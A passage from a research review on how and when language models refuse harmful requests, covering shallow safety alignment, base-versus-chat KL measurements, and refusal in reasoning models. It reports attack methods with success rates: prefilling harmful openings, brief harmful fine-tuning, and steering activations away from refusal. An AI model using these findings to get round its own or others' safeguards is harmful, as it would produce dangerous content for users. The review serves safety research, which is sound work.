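Both accounts so far treat refusal as a contest at a single token. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) found that one model, Sarvam-30B, seems to build its refusal over many tokens. Sarvam-30B is a reasoning model for English and Indian languages, and it often complies with harmful requests in the Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks.

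The researchers added the model's harm direction to its internal state at layer 10. When they did this in a single pass, the refusal token became more likely at that layer, but the effect faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. When they added the direction at every token the model generated, it refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously complied with and 4% of the harmless requests it had previously answered. A random direction of the same size restored about 13% of the refusals on harmful requests.

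The one-pass and many-pass results aren't directly comparable, because the researchers measured the probability of a refusal token in the first test and counted finished answers that refused in the second. Repeating the push also adds more of the harm direction in total. Still, the results suggest that evidence of harm may have to be present over several tokens before a model refuses, which would be another reason a refusal could arrive late. Kompella and Mahajan tested this only in Sarvam-30B and note that a model without written reasoning might behave differently.

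The same study contains evidence for suppression. In the last layer, the specialised sub-networks raised the score of refusing and the attention heads lowered it by nearly as much (an estimated +9.5 against −8.9). Halving that layer's attention output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had answered. The model also newly refused one of 35 harmless requests and became slightly less fluent. A second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also had a late attention layer that lowered refusal.

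Kompella and Mahajan compare the attention layer to a brake, but they estimated its effect on the refusal token's own score, and the output depends on that score relative to the others. Halving an entire layer also weakens everything else the layer does, including any support for continuing the answer. Editing the individual heads that seemed most responsible restored almost no refusals, but this was a weaker test because most of the answers reached the token limit before the model had committed to refusing or complying.

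### Which account fits Claude's late refusal?

Claude 3.5 Haiku had no strong refusal signal right after the puzzle word, so outweighing cannot explain why it kept writing. Something could have suppressed the harm-related features, but the interventions by Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model had not recognized the request as harmful.

Outweighing is the better explanation between the restatement and the second full stop. By then, the features for making the weapon were strong, yet in about 30% of continuations the model still declined to give specifics while keeping the sentence grammatical. That would be surprising if something were suppressing refusal completely. Refusal became very rare only after the first specific detail, and it came back at the full stop. Kwon's results on base models make this explanation more plausible because they show that the pull to continue text already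 in the answer does not depend on safety training.

The "new sentence" features, which this refusal depended on, are harder to interpret. If they direct attention towards the restated request, the refusal signal would have been weaker mid-sentence than the model's features for the request suggest. If they direct attention away from the unfinished explanation, the signal could have been intact even mid-sentence.

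Anthropic found that interference with attention in this model's multiple-choice answers pushed the model toward withholding the answer, whereas suppression of refusal would require the opposite effect. The base version of the model answered every question correctly despite the harmful statement, so this interference, unlike the influence of a prefilled opening in Kwon's models, either arose in post-training or only then began to affect such questions.

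### Experiments that would separate them

The two accounts make different predictions about what happens inside the model in mid-sentence.

| Experiment | Prediction if something suppresses refusal | Prediction if continuing only scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Record the refusal features at every token of the answer | Their activity falls in mid-sentence and recovers after the full stop | Their activity stays level, or grows as harmful text accumulates |
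| Remove the heads or features that favour continuing | The refusal features become more active | The probabilities of the next token change, but the refusal features do not |
| Strengthen refusal by the same amount at each position | The odds of refusing rise by a smaller factor in mid-sentence than at a boundary | The odds rise by the same factor at both |
| Repeat the removal in the base model | Harmful continuations change little, if the suppression came from safety training | Harmful continuations become less common there too |

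The third experiment follows from the invented scores at the start. Raising refusal's score by 2 points took its probability from 0.2% to 1.8% in mid-sentence and from 27% to 73% at the boundary. Both changes multiply the odds of refusing by e², or about 7.4, even though the probabilities rise by very different amounts. A clearly smaller factor in mid-sentence would suggest that something there was cancelling part of the push.

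The experimenter would have to apply the push near the output, because later layers can weaken an earlier push. In Sarvam-30B, a push at layer 10 faded before the last layer, and a researcher who saw only the output might have mistaken that for suppression. The push should also be small enough to keep the model's activity within its normal range. Lindsey and colleagues needed ten times the feature's later activity to produce an early refusal, and that factor of ten might reflect the size of the disturbance more than the balance between refusing and continuing.

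For Claude's late refusal, the most informative test would target attention at the start of the third sentence. A researcher could keep the "new sentence" features active and cut attention to the restated request in one run and to the unfinished explanation in another. If the refusal disappeared only in the first run, it would depend on evidence of harm reaching the current token. A second test, in mid-sentence, would cut attention to the unfinished explanation but not to the restated request. If the model then refused before the full stop, and its refusal features were no more active than before, the half-written explanation had been outweighing the refusal. Both tests would need a control like Kwon's, which removes the same amount of attention from other words, because any large cut can disrupt a sentence.

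## Why does safety training mostly change the first few tokens?

Safety training makes a model more likely to refuse at the start of an answer but does little to make it refuse later. Researchers measured this in 2024 by comparing chat models with their base models, token by token, and have since proposed several explanations. In all of them, ordinary training hardly affects the later tokens, but they have different implications for sentence boundaries, where a late refusal usually has to begin.

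### Measuring the difference between two models

The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a number for how far one set of probabilities lies from another. If the chat model gives token a the probability P(a) and the base model gives it Q(a), then

KL = the sum over all tokens a of P(a) × ln(P(a) ÷ Q(a)).

It is the logarithm of how many times more likely the chat model makes a token than the other model does, averaged over the tokens the chat model would choose. It is zero when the two models give every token the same probability and positive otherwise.

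Suppose a base model would open its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 10% of the time and the chat model 95% of the time. If all other openings count as one option, the KL divergence at that token is 0.95 × ln(9.5) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.90), or about 2.0. Suppose that later in the answer the chat model would continue the sentence 92% of the time and the base model 90% of the time. The divergence there is about 0.002.

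To get a value for every position, researchers choose a request and a finished answer. For position k, they give both models the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and each model computes probabilities for the next token. The researchers calculate the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, then average it over many answers at each position.

Neither model writes the answers in this test, so the result depends on which answers the researchers chose. With harmful answers, it shows how differently the two models would behave partway through complying, which is when a late refusal would happen. The number measures only the size of the difference, so a change in punctuation habits raises it just as a greater tendency to refuse does.

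### The diagnosis of 2024

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) introduced the idea of shallow safety alignment, though its measurements are now dated. Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests, using harmful answers written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In both pairs, the KL divergence between the base and chat models was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

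Those first tokens were almost always the same. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable". In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same Llama model 50 harmful requests from another collection. Every refusal began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill".

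Qi and colleagues then prefilled refusal openings in the responses of the base models, which had no safety training. The table shows the share of requests that the base models answered harmfully, as judged by GPT-4.

| Opening of the answer | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

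Completion pressure probably explains part of the difference between the second and last rows. Many kinds of sentence can begin with "I apologize", but after "but I cannot" the sentence has to continue with something the speaker won't do. Base models are trained on ordinary text that contains many refusals, so they can finish one without any safety training.

A developer could therefore make a base model look almost as safe as a chat model by changing only the first few tokens of its responses. The KL measurements suggest this is roughly what safety training did. The table doesn't show that a base model can tell which requests to refuse, since a forced apology also makes it refuse harmless ones. The chat model has to make that judgement itself by the time it writes its opening.

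The chat models had little protection once a response opened differently. As the researchers prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, harmful compliance rose from near zero to over 50%.

Fine-tuning could remove the protection just as quickly. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The rate at which it complied with harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The gradient, which determines how training changes the model's weights, was largest at the first few tokens, and the model's probabilities also changed most there. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning did less damage when the researchers limited how much the probabilities of the initial tokens could change. This supports the view that much of the protection lay in those tokens.

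### Why training rarely includes a half-written harmful answer

People who write example refusals for supervised fine-tuning naturally refuse at the start. The examples therefore include almost no refusals that come after the beginning of a harmful answer.

Reinforcement learning could in principle fill the gap, because the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. But as Qi and colleagues point out, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it is almost never penalised for continuing one. If it began to comply with one harmful request in 1,000, training on 10,000 answers to such requests would give it about ten chances to learn to recover.

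Preference training does include harmful answers, as the worse reply in a pair, but it only makes the harmful answer less probable as a whole. No example moves from harmful text to a refusal. The reply that people prefer may also be recognisable early. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues trained models on preference datasets with the replies cut short at various points, and found that the information separating better replies from worse ones was often concentrated in the early tokens.

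Gu and colleagues describe another cause. Preference training usually penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, often with a KL divergence, to preserve its general abilities. Changing a few tokens that determine the rest of the answer lets the model satisfy the training preferences while keeping this penalty small.

### Why later tokens may have little effect on training

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that later tokens would have little effect even in a complete training example. They define autoregressive consistency strictly, assuming that after some position in an answer, the base model gives each next token of the example a probability above 1 − ε, where ε can be arbitrarily small. Under this assumption, once the refusal has begun, the base model is already very likely to finish it as the example does.

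The argument then has four steps.

1. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the example answer, and every position contributes its own gradient.
2. The model's weights affect a token's probability through the scores that go into softmax. The gradient at a position is therefore a product of two factors, the effect of the weights on the scores and the effect of the scores on the probabilities.
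3. The second factor is the softmax Jacobian, a table with a row and a column for every token. Its diagonal entries are p(i) × (1 − p(i)), and its other entries are −p(i) × p(j).
4. If one token has nearly all the probability, every entry in the table is close to zero, and so is the gradient at that position.

If the vocabulary has only two tokens, with probabilities p and 1 − p, all four entries of the Jacobian have absolute value p(1 − p). Its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is therefore 2p(1 − p). The norm is 0.5 when both tokens have probability 0.5, and about 0.02, or about 25 times smaller, when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01.

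Lyu and colleagues prove that the norm stays below √(2ε) for any vocabulary size, and they extend the result to many training steps. Because the gradients at late positions are small, each update barely changes the probabilities there, which keeps the gradients small at the next update. The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly to changes in its weights and that total training is limited. Under those assumptions, the trained model stays close to the base model at late positions, including partway through a harmful answer.

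How strongly training pushes on a particular token depends on more than the Jacobian, because training works on the logarithm of the token's probability, which divides the token's row of the Jacobian by that probability. In the two-token example, the push on the scores has size √2 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the token that the training example raises or lowers.

| Token in the training data | Its probability before training | Size of the push |
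|---|---|---|
| First token of a refusal | 0.10 | 1.27 |
| Late token of the same refusal | 0.99 | 0.014 |
| Late token of a harmful answer, which preference training makes less likely | 0.99 | 0.014 |
| First token of a refusal that follows a harmful beginning | 0.01 | 1.40 |

The third row helps explain why preference training leaves the later part of a harmful answer alone even though that text is in the data. In the last row, the Jacobian's norm is again about 0.02, but the push is the largest in the table because the model assigns a very low probability to the example's target token. The weak late gradients therefore come from the usual examples and not from late positions as such, and training on recovery examples relies on this.

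Preference training also makes smaller updates as the model learns. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, multiplies the gradient for each example by a weight that starts at one half and shrinks as the model comes to favour the refusal over the harmful answer. The same weight applies to the whole answer, so a large change in the first few tokens can shrink it before the later tokens have changed much.

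### How near to certain the later tokens are

The theory assumes that the model predicts each next token with probability close to 1. Lyu and colleagues measured these probabilities in the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using refusals and harmful answers to 256 harmful requests. The probability of the exact next token rose sharply after the first few positions but settled nearer 0.5 than 1. They acknowledge the gap and describe the result as evidence for a softer version of their assumption. They also argue that 0.5 is already high for ordinary language, where several wordings can express the same thing.

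That is a fair defence of the idea that a model keeps to its course, but the gradient argument depends on exact tokens. When ε is 0.5, the bound √(2ε) equals 1, and every softmax Jacobian has a norm below 1, so the bound doesn't constrain anything. In the two-token example, the push at a probability of 0.5 is 0.71, more than half the push on the refusal's first token. There are also many more late tokens than early ones. One Llama refusal that Qi and colleagues quote is 325 tokens long, and 300 moderate pushes could outweigh a few strong ones unless they largely cancelled out.

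An average probability of 0.5 could also come from a mix of almost certain tokens, within words and phrases, and very uncertain ones, such as those just after a break. The late gradients would then be concentrated at the uncertain positions, including the starts of sentences. Lyu and colleagues average the probabilities by distance from the start of the answer, so their measurements can't show whether this happens.

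The lack of suitable examples may be the more important cause. It doesn't depend on an assumption about near-certain tokens, and it directly explains why supervised training has so little effect on a model that is already partway through a harmful answer. The gradient argument helps explain why the harmful answers in preference data don't make up for the missing examples.

### Two other explanations

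*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives a different mathematical reason. Young considers training that minimises the expected harm of an answer plus a penalty for moving away from the base model. After each token, the text so far has an expected harm, averaged over the ways the answer could continue. The gradient from harm at each position depends on how much the choice of token there changes that expectation. Once the beginning of an answer settles its harm score, later tokens can't change it, so the gradient from harm at those positions is exactly zero. Young calls the point where this happens the harm horizon.

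The training signal after a harmful opening depends heavily on how the grader scores a partial answer. Suppose a model has written one harmful sentence and has a 5% chance of refusing next. If the grader gives the maximum harm score of 1 to any answer that contains a harmful sentence, stopping doesn't lower the score, so there is no gradient. If the grader gives 0.3 to an answer that stops there and 0.9 to one that continues, the gradient on the refusal's logit is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.6, or about 0.03. At the start of the answer, with a 50% chance of refusing and harm scores of 0 for refusing and 0.9 for complying, it is about 0.23. Training also averages over the answers the model writes, so the smaller gradient arises only in the rare answers that begin harmfully.

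The derivation assumes that the harm score is fixed and known, and Young reports no experiments. Young also notes that a zero gradient shows only where training applies no pressure. The base model might already be safe at those positions.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that safety training starts to change the later tokens but doesn't finish. They attribute this to a training signal that weakens with distance from the start, because later tokens depend on longer contexts while early tokens influence every prediction that follows. They measure unfinished learning by counting "base-favoured" tokens, which are more probable under the base model than under the chat model. In the text after a harmful beginning, they found about 45 such tokens at the first positions and 35 from the fifteenth onwards, compared with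 30 and 25 in harmless answers.

The token count is weak evidence for the explanation. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so whenever two models differ, some tokens must be more likely in the base model, no matter how thorough the training was. Most of the tokens Bach and colleagues found were punctuation, formatting and common words. For this analysis, they also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so the version change may explain part of the difference. They define the size of the gradient at each position, which would test their theory directly, but plot the KL divergence and the token counts instead.

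In a more informative decoding experiment, they lowered the scores of tokens the base model favoured, in proportion to the gap between the two models at each step. This exaggerated the changes from safety training. After four prefilled tokens, the method cut the harmful compliance of Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter chat model from 47.5% to 0.2%, while its results on most general benchmarks changed by at most a point or two. Safety training had therefore left a useful difference beyond the opening, but it was too small to affect the outcome by itself. Four tokens is a short prefill, though, and the difference might fade later in an answer.

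The three explanations lead to different expectations at a full stop in the middle of a harmful answer.

| Explanation | What weakens the training signal | Expected signal at a later sentence boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | The next token is already probable | Stronger than mid-sentence, because the next token is less certain |
| Young | The harm score is already settled | None, unless stopping would still lower the score |
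| Bach and colleagues | Distance from the start of the answer | Weak, and no different from the tokens around it |

A researcher could compare them by recording the gradient at every token during safety training and sorting the tokens by whether they begin a sentence. None of the three papers reports that measurement.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Later models still comply with harmful requests when someone else writes the start of their answer. Bach and colleagues prefilled short affirmative openings for 384 harmful requests and had people judge the answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2023, gave harmful answers to 23.0% of the requests. The rates were 90.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 85.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, both from 2024, and 96.1% for Qwen3-8B, from 2025. The oldest model resisted best, so these results show no general improvement.

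Fewer recent models have been measured token by token. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, Bach and colleagues report that the KL divergence falls from about 1.8 in the early positions to 0.5 in the later ones, still well above zero.

Two methods from late 2026 produce a different pattern. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request before it decides whether to answer. The KL divergence from a version without the safety training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that states the decision, and then faded. Young's theory would suggest this shift toward the decision. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for models that reason before they answer, reports a KL divergence that stays high throughout on safety data and low on general data.

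A high value late in an answer doesn't prove that a model can recover. Young points out that a model uses the same weights at every position, so training that targets the opening also shifts later probabilities. Under Young's assumptions, that shift is unrelated to harm, and after a harmful beginning the chat model would be about as likely to recover as its base model.

Newer base models also complicate the comparison. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) put 200 harmful requests directly to three of them. The base version of Qwen3.5-9B refused 97.5%, and its chat version refused 100%. A Llama base model refused 47.5% and a Ministral one 29.5%. The developers may have filtered the pretraining text or added safety examples to it. When a base model already refuses nearly everything, a small KL divergence no longer means safety is missing, even at the first token. Outside researchers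 can't run the comparison on commercial models such as Claude, because the companies don't release the base versions.

### What this predicts at the end of a sentence

If safety training changed nothing after the first few tokens, a chat model that had begun a harmful answer would turn back only as often as its base model. Sentence boundaries might help a little, because a base model can also write "However" after a full stop, but training would not add to that effect. Some chat models come close to this. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B, with 500 harmful tokens prefilled, refused between 0% and 1.3% of requests on four test sets. The finding in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* that late harm signals have little effect is also consistent with this.

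However, in the tests with unfinished questions, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B switched from a harmful answer to a refusal far more often than the base version did, so safety training had evidently changed what the model did after it had written harmful text. These refusals may have come fairly early, though, since the model had often written only the end of one sentence before refusing. "The first few tokens" has no exact limit, so some of these refusals could fall within it.

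Claude 3.5 Haiku's late refusal is harder to reconcile with purely shallow training. Shallow alignment can explain why hiding the request in a puzzle worked at first, but not why the model later refused, or why it did so at a full stop. The explanation depends only on distance from the start of the answer, so it gives no reason for a refusal to begin at a full stop rather than at a comma the same distance in.

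A KL curve can also look shallow even when a model often recovers. In an invented case, the chat model has a 20% chance of beginning a refusal at the start of each new sentence, the base model has a 1% chance, and the two agree everywhere else. The KL divergence at each sentence start is about 0.43. If sentences are 20 tokens long and end at different positions in different answers, the average at any late position is about 0.02, compared with 2.0 at the opening in the earlier example, so the curve would look almost flat after the first few tokens. Yet the chance of a refusal over the next five sentence starts would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

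Averaging by position therefore hides the effect that matters for late refusals. Young recommends measuring the probability of recovery directly at several positions in a harmful answer. Researchers would also need to separate sentence starts from other tokens and run the same test on the base model.

If a chat model does recover more often than its base model at sentence starts, one reason could be that it uses the same weights at every position. The start of a sentence resembles the start of an answer, so a habit learned for the start of answers might carry over. Young's proof that such side effects are unrelated to harm applies only after the harm score is settled, and the score isn't settled if the grader gives credit for stopping. The developer may also have trained the model on recovery examples, and Anthropic has not published enough about Claude 3.5 Haiku's training to rule that out.

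## When do models that reason first decide to refuse?

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, in the same token-by-token loop, with special markers between the two parts. The probability of a reasoning trace t followed by an answer y to a request x is

P(t, y given x) = P(t given x) × P(y given x and t).

A model that reasons first can restate a harmful request, start planning an answer, notice the harm and drop the plan before it begins its visible answer. The refusal distance there is then zero, even if the model took hundreds of tokens to decide to refuse. Completion pressure still acts on each sentence of the reasoning, but finishing one of those sentences does not commit the model to a harmful answer. Reasoning first helps only if the model can still drop its plan partway through.

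### How far the reasoning settles the answer

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi studied one model in *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations* (2025) and expanded the work in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2026). The later version covers four open models. Three learned to reason by imitating a larger model's traces, and the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, learned through reinforcement learning. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline requests, the researchers sampled five traces, then five answers from each trace. GPT-OSS-20B also served as the judge, scoring every answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing compliance) without seeing the reasoning. Its scores were close to those of GPT-4o-mini on a sample of 200 answers.

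If the trace settles the outcome, answers that share a trace should agree even when different traces lead to different outcomes.

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation over all answers to a request | Standard deviation over answers that share a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
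| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The drop between the last two columns exaggerates the effect. If one answer in 25 complies fully and the rest refuse, the standard deviation over all 25 is 0.20. The average of the standard deviations within the five traces is only 0.08, whichever trace the compliant answer came from, because the other four traces contribute zero. Part of the drop in the first three models could arise this way, but GPT-OSS-20B's drop of more than 90% is too large to be explained this way.

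Individual requests give clearer evidence. For one request, five traces from the Llama-based model were each followed by ten answers, and all ten answers from the same trace got the same score. The scores for the five traces were 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. If each answer had an independent 40% chance of complying, ten answers from the same trace would all agree less than 1% of the time.

### Sampling again from every sentence

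Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted a method from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) to find where in a trace the outcome is settled. The original method, developed for mathematics problems, splits a trace into sentences and has the model continue from each split to a final answer 100 times. A sentence's importance is the KL divergence between the distribution of answers that follow it and the distribution of answers the model reaches when it writes something with a different meaning in its place. Planning and backtracking sentences were more important than sentences that contained calculations.

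Bogdan and colleagues also tried making the model answer immediately at each cut. This shows what the model would answer at that point, but it can miss the importance of an early sentence if the model reliably writes something decisive later. They chose sentences as a convenient unit because a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to mix several steps. They did not test whether models make decisions at sentence ends.

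Yamaguchi and colleagues cut reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B at various points and sampled ten continuations from each cut. They kept only the 32 prompts for which the standard deviation was above 0.43 over all answers and below 0.03 within a trace. When every trace settles on one outcome, a split of four traces to one gives a standard deviation of 0.40 and a split of three to two gives 0.49, so the first threshold selects prompts on which the model was almost evenly divided. The second ensures that the trace determines the answer. The results can therefore show where in a trace the decision occurs when the trace determines the outcome, but not how often reasoning determines the outcome in general.

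In the Llama-based model, the outcome on some of these prompts depended on the first sentence of the reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, refusal developed more gradually over the trace. The researchers suggest that a model trained to imitate reasoning traces may learn to write what looks like deliberation without actually deliberating, but the two models also differ in size, so the comparison can't show whether training caused the difference.

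Ten continuations give only a rough estimate of the probability of complying at each cut. If the true probability is 50%, the standard error is 0.16, and the difference between two neighbouring cuts has a standard error of 0.22. A shift of less than about 0.4 from one sentence to the next could therefore be due to chance. Even a drop from 50% to zero is a shift of only 0.5, so the large early jumps are more believable than the details of a gradual curve.

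### Does an opening in the reasoning bind what follows?

Yamaguchi and colleagues fixed the opening sentence of the reasoning and sampled 15 runs from it. Their additional results cover 23 openings that the Llama-based model had written for five requests. Seven openings stated what a user was asking for, and each had an average score of 0.00. Thirteen treated the task as the model's own, with averages from 0.32 to 0.99. On one request, two openings that differed by a few words averaged 0.86 and 0.32.

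The same openings had similar effects in the Qwen-based model, which learned from the same teacher. Openings towards refusal averaged between 0.00 and 0.07, and openings towards compliance between 0.51 and 1.00. In these examples, an opening towards refusal almost always led to refusal, while an opening towards compliance often left a real chance of refusal.

Even a very short safety-related opening can reduce harmful compliance. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) fixed one to eight such tokens at the start of the reasoning. Harmful compliance fell from 49% to 16–28% in the Qwen-based model and from 37% to 4–11% in the Llama-based one. A single token worked about as well as eight. These models nearly always begin with a word like "Okay", even when they go on to refuse, so part of the improvement could come from replacing that word. A neutral opening of the same length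 would test this.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) reports that the effect of a safety opening varied widely between models and that the opening also increased mistaken refusals. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, harmful compliance fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. In GPT-OSS-20B, both rates changed by about four points. The opening made the models more likely to refuse in general but did little to help them distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

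Ri and colleagues also checked whether apparent changes of mind later in the reasoning affected the final answer. Three commercial models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained a swing between refusal and compliance. The researchers then sampled 100 answers from the text before each swing and 100 from the text after it. Between 71% and 92% of swings made no statistically significant difference, usually because at least 95% of the answers already fell on one side. When a swing did have a significant effect, it nearly always went in the direction the words suggested. Real changes of mind do happen, but much less often than the wording of the reasoning suggests.

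The reasoning constrains the visible answer less than these results might suggest. Yang, Meier and colleagues had the Llama-based model write new reasoning while they steered its internal activity away from refusal, and it complied with 94% of the harmful requests. When they kept the new reasoning but stopped steering, it complied with 48%. The written reasoning alone accounted for about half of the effect, and the model's internal state could still lead it to refuse after compliant reasoning.

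In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) found that planting compliant reasoning in three 2026 models had almost no effect by itself, but planting an opening in the visible answer had a large effect in two of them. This is consistent with the start of the answer being a strong boundary. As is usual with prefilling, the evidence is weaker because the models did not write that reasoning themselves.

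### Conflicting signals inside the models

Yamaguchi and colleagues first argued that their Llama-based model decides whether to refuse during its reasoning, not at the end of the prompt. A classifier predicted refusals better from the first 150 reasoning tokens than from the last three tokens before the reasoning. They had only 81 examples, but an intervention supported the claim. They computed a "caution" direction from the reasoning tokens and removed it from the model's activity. This raised the average score on requests the model had refused from 0.00 to 0.78, or to 0.69 when they removed the direction only during the reasoning. Removing a direction computed from the end of the prompt had almost no effect.

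Ri and colleagues found the opposite in four other models, including GPT-OSS-20B. A classifier given the model's internal state at the first reasoning token predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal, with scores between 0.84 and 0.95 (chance is 0.5). A classifier given only the token itself did little better than chance.

These findings are compatible. A classifier can do well across thousands of requests because most have a predictable outcome. But for any one request, the state at the first token is the same in every run that begins with the same word, so it can't predict which of those runs will refuse. On high-variance prompts, that state doesn't determine the outcome, which has to depend on what the model writes next.

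Measurements of the refusal signal over the rest of the trace also conflict. Yang, Yu and colleagues compared reasoning models with chat models from the same families and found that the signal in the reasoning models dropped sharply at the first generated token. Yin and colleagues instead found that the signal rose gradually and then fell at the closing markers of the reasoning. Both groups tested the same 7- and 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek models.

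Both findings could be right if the signal falls at the start, recovers during the reasoning and falls again at the end. The two studies also measured different things. Yang, Yu and colleagues projected the model's state onto directions taken from a chat model's safety heads. Yin and colleagues trained their classifier on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so a high score partway through a trace could reflect a harmful topic rather than an upcoming refusal.

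The collapse of the refusal signal at the end of reasoning is the more surprising result if boundaries help models refuse. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's late refusal, a boundary allowed the model to stop complying. In the poorly aligned reasoning models, the signal disappeared at the strongest boundary in the text. Better aligned models, such as Qwen3's reasoning version, showed little or no drop, and in some the signal rose. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short in poorly aligned models, the drop shrank and the models refused more often. A boundary seems to let a model switch to whichever continuation is strongest at that point, and in the poorly aligned models that was often compliance.

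### Are sentence ends decision points?

The method of Yamaguchi and colleagues can't show when a model that reasons first decides to refuse, because it samples only at sentence ends. Let V(k) be the average final score over all continuations of the first k tokens. V(k) equals the average of V(k + 1) over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so it can change only at a token where the model had alternatives that lead to different outcomes. The change over a sentence is the sum of the changes at its tokens, but sampling only at sentence ends assigns the whole change to one point.

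Suppose a trace starts with V = 0.5. At the fourth token, the model either describes the user's request, which lowers V to 0.1, or takes up the task, which raises it to 0.9. V then stays the same for the rest of the sentence. Sampling at sentence ends would correctly identify the first sentence as decisive, but it would not show that the decision came at the fourth token rather than at the full stop.

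The fixed openings suggest that something like this happens. All of them ended at a sentence boundary, yet their outcomes ranged from certain refusal to almost certain compliance, so the difference must come from the words before the full stop. On one request, two openings began almost identically but ended differently. The model refused in every run after one of them, while the other averaged 0.81.

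Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, claim to have found "decision-locking points" in reasoning, which they identify by a drop in entropy. Average entropy was 1.30 just before passages in which the model questioned itself and about 1.5 before other passages. Their method checks entropy only after line breaks, so it couldn't find such points elsewhere. Their interpretation is also doubtful, because self-questioning passages were the most likely to lead directly into safe reasoning, which would be odd if the decision had already locked. The low entropy might only mean that the model was sure its next word would be something like "Wait". *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers don't agree on what entropy in a reasoning trace measures.

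A sentence's place in the reasoning may matter more than its punctuation. In *SafeKey*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observed that reasoning models usually restate the request and that the next sentence indicates whether the answer will be safe. In a hand-checked sample of 30 responses from the Llama-based model, 86.7% contained such a sentence. Claude 3.5 Haiku also refused in the sentence after its restatement. Zhou and colleagues then gave a safety-trained version of the Llama-based model 148 restatements from successful jailbreaks of that version. When it read only the restatement, it judged the request unsafe 80.4% of the time. Every request was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%, but the result suggests that the model often had the evidence it needed and didn't use it.

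Reasoning models also settle early when their traces are cut without regard to punctuation, so that finding is not a product of cutting at sentences. Ri and colleagues cut traces at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length and sampled eight answers from each cut. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. This measure is 1 when the answers split evenly, and 0.2 corresponds to about 95% agreement. It was below 0.2 on average after the first fifth of the reasoning. But a fifth of a trace can contain many sentences, so these cuts don't show where within that fifth the outcome was settled.

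Even much finer cuts may be too coarse to show where in a sentence a model decides. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies when GPT-OSS-20B commits to an action by sampling at points typically 20 tokens apart. Its 2.37 million reasoning tokens form about 154,000 sentences, or roughly 15 tokens each, so consecutive samples are usually further apart than sentence ends. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) examines alternatives at individual tokens and uses a statistical test to find abrupt changes in the outcome.

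Applied to refusals, that method could show whether V moves mostly in the first few tokens after a full stop or also inside sentences. There is some reason to expect both. In mathematical reasoning, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* found that the most uncertain tokens were often connecting words such as "however" and "because", which appear both within and between sentences. Sampling at every token would take about 15 times as much computation as sampling at every sentence of that length, but researchers could do it only in the few sentences across which the outcome changed.

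## Can a model be trained to stop in the middle of an answer?

Training can teach a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. In the first experiments, training on a few hundred examples cut harmful compliance after a short prefill from about half to a few percent. It's less clear whether a model can learn to stop mid-sentence, because most studies measure whether the model refuses, not where the refusal starts. Other methods instead give the model another point at which it can refuse.

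### Recovery examples

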